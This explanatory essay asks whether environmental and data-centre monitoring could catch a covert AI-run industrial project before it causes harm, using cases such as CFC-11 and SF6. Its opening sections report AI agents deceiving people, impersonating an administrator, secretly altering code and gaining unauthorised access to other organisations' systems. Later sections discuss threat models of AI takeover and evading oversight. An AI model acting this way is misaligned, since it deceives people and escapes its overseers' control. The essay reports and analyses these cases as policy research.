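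Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risks from the company's own systems as of 15 July 2026. It argues that Anthropic's Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do something harmful without anyone noticing. It acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than testers realise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from very low in February to low.

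In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of this conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

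The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, that reason will weaken as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers the risk that AI could greatly speed up AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

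No public evidence shows that an AI system has decided by itself to cause human extinction. But AI agents have acted covertly and deceived people for more limited purposes. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed advanced models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later events.

Some agents have behaved deceptively outside simulations too. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. They created an account whose name looked almost identical to an administrator's. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents tried to manipulate people using invented human identities. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and obscures other problems. These agents had a small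 part of RAND's fourth capability, but deceiving a few people online is far easier than hiding an industry.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents known by then, along with the one in the British test, partly to poor security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

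That last problem could matter for physical projects. Vermeer argues that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But an AI system might cause a less extreme disaster without aiming to harm people, if it pursued a task and gave no weight to the damage.

Anthropic also had trouble finding all the incidents, even though it had transcripts of what the models did. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases, but missed a batch that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

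## Detection time compared with time to harm

A seven-month delay, like the one before Anthropic found its fourth incident, could be harmless or disastrous depending on how fast the damage comes. Monitoring prevents harm only if people get through all five stages, from recording a signal to acting on it, before the damage becomes unavoidable:

time to record + recognise + locate + attribute + act < harm timeline.

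The first two terms are the detection latency. Adding the terms works only if each stage starts when the previous one ends, which isn't always true. In the CFC-11 case, campaigners knew the names of some producers about a year before atmospheric scientists published the source region. A safer measure is the calendar time from the day a project starts to the day someone stops it.

Speeding up a short stage hardly changes the total time. If four stages take a week each and the fifth takes three years, finishing the first four instantly saves only four weeks.

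### Where the time went

A dash in the table means that there is no public date.

| Case | Start | Recorded | Recognised | Located | Attributed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in China | About 2013 | From 2013 | 2016, published May 2018 | 2019 (region) | June–July 2018 (some sites) | From July 2018 |
| SF6 in Germany | – | 2020 | 2020–2023 | 2023 (district) | December 2025 | 86% cut by September 2025, still leaking a year later |
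| Ruthenium-106 | 26 September 2017 (estimate) | Late September 2017 | 2 October 2017 | 8 October 2017 (region) | July 2019 (likely site) | – |
| Methane alerts | – | Day of the satellite pass | Usually within 7 days | Usually within 7 days | Usually within 7 days | – for most alerts |
| Ajman data center | By 3 May 2024 | 3 May 2024 | – | October 2024 (announced) | October 2024 (announced) | Nothing to stop |
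| Extra turbines in Memphis | – | 31 March 2025 | April 2025 | Already known | Already known | By October 2025 |

Scientists needed several years of data to recognize the extra CFC-11, because it changed the yearly trend so little. After they published their findings, the Chinese authorities demolished the first two factories within about two months.

Recognizing the ruthenium-106 release took only about six days because the normal reading is practically zero. The paper that named Mayak as a likely source came almost 22 months after the first alert, and Russia never accepted responsibility. Measurements at the site might have shown whether it was the source, but outsiders could not take them. Most of the release was over before the first alert, so no later investigation could have prevented it.

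The German SF6 case was slow at several stages. The Frankfurt scientists saw odd readings in 2020, but according to Industry Decarbonization they needed time to be sure enough to raise the alarm. They warned the authorities in 2023, and the leaks were still not fully closed when Spiegelsberger wrote about them in September 2026. The attribution date in the table is when journalists named the plant. Officials must have connected the plant with the gas earlier, since its emissions had already fallen. The total delay is unknown because nobody has established when the large emissions began.

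Methane alerts reach governments quickly, but most go unanswered. In Memphis, local people already knew the site and its owner, so a photograph was enough to start a dispute about the turbines.

A satellite can photograph a project months before anyone recognizes what it is. In Ajman, a May 2024 image showed fenced construction yards more than five months before the developer announced the data center, but the Federation of American Scientists' analyst interpreted the image later, knowing what the site had become. The yards stood next to a large housing development, and without that knowledge, a viewer would have found little in the image to identify them as the start of a data center.

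### Decades, weeks and months

The harm timelines for different projects vary far more than the detection times. For a long-lived greenhouse gas, a simple estimate is

harm timeline = dangerous amount ÷ amount released per year.

Releasing 300 megatons of gas, in line with Vermeer's figure for extinction, would take a century at 3 megatons a year and ten years at 30. In the CFC-11 case, about five and a half years passed between the start of the rise and the first demolitions. After a delay of that length, 5.5 percent of the gas would have been released at the slower rate and 55 percent at the faster one.

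However, a faster release is easier to notice. Thirty megatons a year is more than 2,000 times the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, so noticing it should take much less than five years if stations were measuring the gas. Most of the delay would probably come from finding the plants and shutting them down.

Stopping the release late would prevent further emissions but would not undo the damage, because these gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, as Vermeer notes in Scientific American. The calculation also fails if someone stockpiles the gas and releases it all at once, because investigators would have to find the tanks beforehand.

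A pandemic can become unstoppable within weeks or months. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Ten weeks later, on 11 March 2020, it called COVID-19 a pandemic, having counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Delay also does more harm in an epidemic because early cases multiply. If infections double every five days, waiting a month makes the outbreak 64 times as large. In the slower gas scenario, waiting a month adds less than 0.1% of the dangerous amount.

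A large AI training run takes months, though the length depends on the number of chips:

training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful calculations per chip per second).

An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A hypothetical run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ calculations would therefore take about five months on 100,000 H100s, or about two weeks on a million. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s if past trends continued.

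If the finished model is the danger, the time to harm arguably runs only until someone can copy the model to other computers, because closing the original data center would then achieve little. It therefore matters whether anyone notices the building before training starts.

### The warning that construction gives

Among the sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times were forecasts, including xAI's plan to build Colossus 2 in 12 months. A year later, Epoch said the largest sites went from empty land to operation in under two years.

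A site can start work well before it reaches full size. In 2025, Epoch forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027. On that schedule, a deadline for intervening based on the final date would fall 18 months after the first computers started running.

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible land clearing, or to a permit that shows work has begun. When it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fitting out the interior and installing servers. An analyst who spots the clearing could have a year or more to respond, whereas one who recognises the site only from its finished roof may have about five months. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days when the weather allows, so a shortage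 of images is unlikely to be the main cause of delay for a site that someone is already watching.

A developer's application for a grid connection may reveal its plans long before construction starts. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of an American data center usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the national average wait for power is four years. But some companies avoid part of the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did with its turbines in Memphis.

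An existing site gives much less notice. GlobeSt reports that Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center and switched to advanced AI work in early 2025. Its expected power capacity then rose from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. That expansion required new equipment that analysts could see, but the change of purpose might have left no sign outside. An AI system that misused computers already in operation would involve no construction to detect.

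### Would an extinction threat be slow?

RAND's extinction study gives some reason for optimism about timing. According to Vermeer, an AI would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed, and would still have work to do after society began to collapse. Both requirements imply a long campaign, during which people could notice and respond.

This reasoning fits the greenhouse gas scenario best. The Sociable quotes RAND as saying that the AI would have to obscure "its intent, its actions, and the effects of those actions". Hiding the effects would be especially difficult with several independent networks measuring the gas for years. Responses as slow as those to CFC-11 and SF6 might be fast enough if the release took a century, but might not be if it took a decade.

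The reasoning is much less comforting for a pandemic. That scenario is slow because reaching isolated survivors takes time after the disease has spread everywhere else. The extra time might save the species, but it would come too late for most of the people alive at the start.

The endpoint for measuring time to harm is also disputed. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that an AI could first take control and then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". On this view, the time to harm ends when people lose the power to stop the AI, even if the deaths occur much later, so detection has to come before that point. Similarly, the Dutch army surrendered about five days after Germany invaded in 1940, and closely monitoring the five-year occupation that followed would not have restored it.

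This objection is sound if an AI could gain control quickly by digital means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. But we can infer little from an assessment of current systems about how fast a future one might gain control.

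The historical record therefore supports RAND's optimism for only some projects. It is most relevant to a gas release lasting decades, where a response that took several years could still prevent most of the harm. Large new data centers probably take long enough to build that someone could notice them in countries with public permits and plenty of satellite images, though a government would also have to be ready to intervene.

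Nuclear projects are harder to judge because, although building a plant takes years, the ruthenium case shows only that stations can quickly detect a leak. Stratospheric aerosols could begin cooling the climate within months, faster than several of the responses in the table. But the particles last only a year or two, so stopping an early release could still limit the harm. Little evidence supports applying RAND's optimism to pandemics, training runs in existing data centers or a takeover carried out through computers.

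### If AI speeds up the builders

AI could shorten the time to harm by designing plants, ordering parts and coordinating contractors faster. The clearest evidence about construction speed still comes from human companies. The Ajman developer originally promised to finish in 15 months, then postponed completion by more than a year. The Federation's analyst put the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Colossus 2, which was projected to take 12 months, shows that a company with enough money and urgency may aim for a much faster schedule than usual.

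How much AI could speed up a project depends on what is delaying it. An industry report that Lovely cites identifies power delivery, rather than construction, as the bottleneck for data centers. Suppose construction and the grid connection start on the same day, and construction takes two years while the connection takes four. Halving the construction time would not change the opening date. For the data center to open sooner, AI would have to shorten the wait for power or help the developer do without the grid.

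Larger projects can also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that AI companies could once rent the small amounts of computing they needed, but by the 2020s they had to buy tens of thousands of chips, which took long to negotiate and deliver. Scaling up further requires new data centers and more chip factories, which take several years to build. An AI system that needed a larger project than anyone had built before would face similar delays unless it found a faster process.

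Robots could eventually shorten the time to harm by working around the clock and building more robots. Better design might also shorten it by reducing how much has to be built, and a smaller project could take longer to detect. Construction times from 2025 and 2026 are therefore a reasonable guide to projects that rely on today's contractors and suppliers, but not to an economy run by robots.

### If AI speeds up the watchers

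The UN's methane detection system already uses AI, which lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. Similar tools could compare new satellite images with old ones or search air measurements for unexplained spikes.

Searching archives that already contain the evidence would probably save the most time. Spikes of CFC-11 had been growing at two Asian stations since 2013, but the inversion that traced them to eastern China did not appear until 2019. A program that routinely looked for such changes might have prompted that work years earlier. It could also have flagged the fenced yards in Ajman, but it could have flagged a great many other building sites too.

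Better software cannot shorten every delay in detection. Processing a filter at a treaty station takes three days, and the excess CFC-11 had to build up before it showed in the global average. A better program might recognise a trend sooner, but the signal would still be weak and the winds uncertain.

Faster analysis also does not shorten the later stages. If the Frankfurt scientists had needed three months instead of three years to become confident about SF6, and the later stages had taken as long as they did, the authorities would still have been dealing with the leaks three years after the warning. For methane, cutting the time to an alert from seven days to one hour would save less than a week, while some operators take months to make a repair or never respond.

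AI could therefore bring the harm forward by years if it sped up a builder's slowest step, such as getting power. It would help monitors very little with a step that already takes a few days, and most where recognizing the problem takes years, as it did with CFC-11. Even then, it would help only if someone acted on the result.

### After the finding

The time between finding a problem and fixing it was shortest where there was already a rule to enforce. China had banned CFC-11 production before the scientists' discovery, so officials did not have to debate whether the factories were legal.

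German officials had fewer options because they could not legally shut down the plant. If it kept emitting about 30 tonnes of SF6 a year, the delay of roughly two years between the 2023 warning and September 2025 added about 60 tonnes. By Industry Decarbonization's conversion, that has the same warming effect as more than 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both figures would be lower if emissions fell before September 2025.

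It also helps if someone has the job of receiving and answering warnings. Countries that have named a contact for methane alerts respond far more often than those that have not, though those countries may also care more about methane.

A response to an AI-run project would have to deal with both the software and the physical work. Axios describes efforts to build kill switches and other safeguards that could stop rogue agents. Switching off the system might end its planning, but contractors could keep carrying out orders they had already received, and tanks could keep leaking. Officials would need the authority to enter the site, suspend the work and make any dangerous equipment safe. If they started drafting those powers only after the first alarm, the drafting would also use up time available to prevent harm.

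## Gaps in coverage, access and funding

Officials can act only on what someone has measured, and most discoveries so far happened near good instruments. The German SF6 source, for example, might have gone unnoticed without an observatory nearby.

### Regions the stations barely see

Tracing an industrial gas to a region requires monitoring stations downwind of that region. Sunyoung Park, who runs the Gosan station in South Korea, told Cooling Post in 2019 that the measurements used to trace CFC-11 were sensitive only to eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula. The rest of the AGAGE network covered parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. Matthew Rigby, who led the CFC-11 study, told Eos that the networks did not cover India, Africa or South America at all.

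Rigby was talking about pinpointing sources. The remote stations would probably still detect a very large release from an unmonitored region, but scientists might struggle to say much more than which hemisphere it came from. A small release might never stand out.

*Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), an article from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that after the CFC-11 case, the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel concluded in a white paper that regional monitoring was insufficient to identify the sources of anomalous emissions. In November 2026 the treaty's member countries, called parties, were still discussing where to put new stations. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says those talks focused on underrepresented regions, particularly in the Global South.

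A discrepancy in emissions can last long after it is discovered, as with HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Dulguerov and colleagues report that air measurements put global emissions at about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, whereas known sources and reported destruction implied only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. They estimate that 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes are unexplained, close to the first estimate of the CFC-11 increase. Better coverage would explain only part of the excess, since some of it came from eastern China, which the stations observe well.

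A discrepancy like this also makes a new one harder to recognise. If 10,000 tonnes of a gas are already unexplained, another 1,000 tonnes could easily be mistaken for a change in the existing discrepancy. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share emission estimates based on air measurements but did not require it. They also asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

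### From a white paper to pilot stations

The parties have spent five years preparing to fill the gaps. In 2021, through *Decision XXXIII/4*, they asked for a study of regional monitoring options, gaps in coverage and costs.

The next year's *Decision XXXIV/5* is about where emissions come from, although its title refers to "gaps in the global coverage of atmospheric monitoring". The parties asked their technical experts which chemical processes were likely to release substantial amounts of controlled substances, how best to limit the releases, and what remained unknown about the sources. The answers could help investigators distinguish a leak at a licensed plant from undeclared production, but they would not cover the cost of monitoring stations. The parties returned to costs in 2023, in *Decision XXXV/14*, which also covered mapping possible station locations.

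Money for evaluating sites followed. The parties set aside $400,000 for 2025 in *Decision XXXVI/1* and another $100,000 for 2026 in *Decision XXXVII/1*.

Before choosing a site for a monitoring station, scientists may use a computer simulation to test it. They invent a set of emissions, calculate what an instrument there would record, and check whether an inversion can recover the invented emissions. If it can't, the station would add little to the emissions map. They then collect air in flasks at the site, in two rounds, to see whether real samples are as informative as the simulation suggested.

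The largest sum came in June 2026 from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty. Its executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). It added $1.8 million to operate three other stations that a smaller trust fund is due to establish.

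Up to $1.73 million of the pilot money is for preparation. That leaves roughly $7.5 million, or about $2.5 million per station, for equipment, training and up to five years of running costs.

None of this will produce data soon. The committee asked to receive the first proposals, which cover only preparation, at its 102nd meeting. It held its 96th meeting in May 2025 and its 98th in June 2026. At that pace, the 102nd would be around mid-2028, ten years after *Nature* published the CFC-11 discovery. Some work might start earlier, because the committee's model agreement with host countries has columns for payments from 2027.

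At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties acknowledged that monitoring was important, but they could not agree on matters such as operational arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision on monitoring. The fund's $9.25 million doesn't depend on a new decision, but countries that might host a station still lack agreed terms.

### Keeping the existing instruments running

New stations help less if old ones close. In September 2026, WMO warned that the global network of ground stations used to track the ozone layer's recovery was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). At the same time, WMO (2026) reported in its annual ozone bulletin that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, and listed atmospheric monitoring as essential for informing policy. The ozone layer's recovery may make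 monitoring seem like an easy place to save money.

The warning is only indirect evidence about detecting covert industry, because ozone stations mostly don't measure industrial gases. The core of WMO's ozone network is more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer instruments in 55 countries, which measure the total amount of ozone overhead and would not detect CFC-11 or SF6. The ozone network could shrink without AGAGE or NOAA losing any stations, or the reverse could happen.

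The ozone network shows how monitoring can decline without anybody deciding to end it. Many of its instruments are old. Brewers need calibrating every two years and Dobsons every five, often with money from outside WMO's regular budget. Dulguerov and colleagues also report that Japan's regional calibration and quality centre, which served Asia and the south-west Pacific, has closed. A station that loses such support may keep producing measurements, but scientists will have less reason to trust small changes in them.

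Trace-gas monitoring depends heavily on American budgets. NOAA's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year proposed closing its research office, which includes the Boulder laboratory that analyses the CFC-11 flasks. Congress kept the office funded that year, but any later budget could propose closing it again. This uncertainty is especially damaging to long records, because nobody can go back and collect the air from a missing year.

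Satellites can fail with much less warning, as MethaneSAT did in 2025. That year Europe launched Sentinel-4, which observes air pollution over Europe and North Africa every hour, and Sentinel-5, which continues daily global methane measurements like TROPOMI's. Neither can replace ground stations for tracing fluorinated gases to a factory.

### Why measure the same gas twice

The CFC-11 case is a good argument for having NOAA and AGAGE measure many of the same gases, even on a limited budget. Before 2012, the two networks' CFC-11 records differed by about 0.2 ppt a year, equivalent to nearly 5 Gg of emissions a year, or more than a third of the increase that NOAA later reported. With only one network, there would have been no second record to reveal the problem.

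The comparison was just as useful once the rise had begun. Rigby and colleagues estimated the global increase separately from each network's data and got 17 ± 3 Gg a year from NOAA's and 11 ± 3 from AGAGE's. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty in the difference between them would be

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 Gg a year.

The actual difference of 6 Gg is about 1.4 times that, which is not especially surprising. The networks disagreed about the size of the increase, but both found one, so the discovery was much harder to dismiss as the result of a faulty instrument or a bad cylinder of reference gas.

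Duplicate measurements don't expose errors in shared assumptions. Rigby and colleagues assumed the same atmospheric lifetime for CFC-11 in both calculations, so a wrong lifetime would have shifted both totals in the same direction. US budget cuts could also hurt both networks at once, because NOAA is an American agency and Cooling Post describes AGAGE as sponsored by NASA. Some stations have other support, though, such as the one at Hateruma, which Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs.

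New stations can either check existing measurements or cover new places. *Decision XXXVI/1* lists avoiding duplication with existing and planned coverage among its criteria for new sites. This is sensible for a region with no station, where a first instrument adds more than a second one would in Europe. The criteria also include the ability to coordinate calibration with other stations. Regular calibration comparisons would provide some of the benefit of a duplicate network at a much lower cost, but they would not help if the region's only station broke down or its government stopped releasing data.

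### No one looks across the networks

Each monitoring system has its own purpose and its own rules about who can see the data:

| System | Main purpose | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA and AGAGE stations | Ozone layer and climate | Anyone, once published |
| Test-ban treaty stations | Nuclear explosions | Governments that signed the treaty, and researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
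| UN methane alerts | Large methane leaks | Governments and some operators first, the public after 30 days |
| Electricity meters | Billing and running the grid | Mainly the utility |
| Epoch AI's database | AI computing capacity | Anyone |

No international body appears to be responsible for comparing these records to look for an unexplained project. An analyst at one organisation might see a puzzling building site and an analyst at another might see a strange gas reading, but neither would have a reason to contact the other.

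A made-up example shows what they could be missing. Suppose that one industrial site in 100,000 is part of a covert project, and that an unusual power load is ten times as common at covert sites as at ordinary ones. Finding such a load raises the odds to about 1 in 10,000, which would hardly justify an inspection. If the site also has undeclared construction and an unexplained gas, and each of those is ten times as common at covert sites too, the odds become

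1/100,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1/100.

An inspector might well visit a site with odds of 1 in 100. But this calculation treats the three signs as independent, which they often won't be. A company that opens an ordinary factory without the right permits could produce all three at once, so the true odds would be lower. Whoever combined the records would need both the records and people who understood each kind of data.

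The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, which WMO and the UN Environment Programme produce every four years, is the closest thing to a regular review of the industrial gases. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full report is due on 31 December. Its chapter on ozone-depleting substances and related gases has three lead authors, including Sunyoung Park and Andreas Engel, whose group found the German SF6 source. The assessment also covers how stratospheric aerosol injection would affect the ozone layer.

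The assessment draws on the right expertise, but its timetable suits scientific review rather than urgent warnings. According to NOAA's schedule, journals had to accept every paper it cites by 1 June 2026. A discovery published that autumn would have to wait for the next full assessment, in about 2030. Scientists can warn governments directly, as they did about SF6, but that depends on somebody noticing the problem.

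The changes that the Montreal Protocol's parties discussed in 2026 would not fill this role either. Some proposals concerned new stations for gases the treaty already controls. Others, which the parties postponed to 2027, concerned better licensing, data reporting and information exchange to combat illegal trade. WMO may set up the pilot stations, which would give it more influence over monitoring but no duty to investigate a suspicious factory. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence includes monitoring of chips and data centers. Inspectors under such a treaty could ask for satellite images and electricity records, but they would have no obvious reason to follow up the detection of an unusual gas.

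A dedicated agency is arguably premature, since nobody has found an AI running a covert industrial project. A small group that met a few times a year to compare anomalies would be a more proportionate start. The group would be useful even if people had caused every anomaly, because the methane leaks, by-products and illegal factories on record all did damage.

### What stands in the way

Cost is a fairly weak objection to closing the gaps, at least for the first few stations. In Kigali the parties agreed on a $695 million budget for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. The $11 million for all six stations is about 1.6 percent of that, though some of it will be spent after 2029.

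Paying for the stations indefinitely is harder. The fund promises to cover running costs for up to five years. At its 107th meeting, probably around the end of 2030, its committee plans to review what happens after that. A global trend can take several years to emerge, so closing a station after five years might end its record just as it became useful.

The treaty's administration also has money problems. At a meeting in July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat presented a projection that assumed it would spend 85 percent of its budget and receive 75 percent of the contributions it was owed. Under those assumptions, its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 and it could no longer operate. The parties have already started to cut costs, for instance by shortening a 2027 meeting from five days to four.

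National sovereignty has been harder to deal with. The parties agreed to evaluate sites only in countries that volunteered, and stressed the importance of consulting a country before taking even exploratory measurements there. A host country also takes some risk, because its station might expose its own companies or its neighbours', as the Gosan station in South Korea helped to expose production in China. Discussions in Kigali included liability, governance and data-sharing.

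When a government refuses to host a monitoring station, scientists may still get a partial view from a station in a neighbouring country, because air crosses borders. That view might be poor if the country is large and few of its neighbours agree to host stations.

The Multilateral Fund has also tried to prevent countries from accepting a station and then withholding the results. Before receiving preparation money, a government must promise in writing that the data will be open. Later payments depend on the data having been open, and the country must return the equipment if the data stop. These conditions protect what *Observing Today, Protecting Tomorrow*, from the secretariats of the three BRS Conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste, calls "an independent check" on illegal production and poor reporting. They may also discourage the governments with the most to hide from accepting a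 station.

Open data can worry honest companies as well. If only one factory in a region makes a certain gas, an estimate of the region's emissions is effectively an estimate of the factory's. Competitors might use it to guess at production, and a public accusation based on an inversion with a wide margin of error could harm the company. Baden-Württemberg's environment minister gave a similar reason for not naming Solvay sooner. Showing preliminary results to inspectors before the public would reduce the risk, but people in Germany also criticised officials for keeping quiet too long. The UN's 30-day delay for methane data is a reasonable compromise, since it gives an operator time to respond and sets a date for publication.

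Monitoring electricity use raises much greater privacy concerns than measuring CFC-11 in the air, because electricity readings can show when people are at home and what they do there. Sacramento's utility ended up in court after giving police lists of customers who used a lot of power. Searching electricity records for small groups of AI chips would mean examining many ordinary customers to find a few suspicious ones. A utility could limit the intrusion by checking only large commercial loads, but it would then miss the smallest computing sites, which are also hard to find by satellite.
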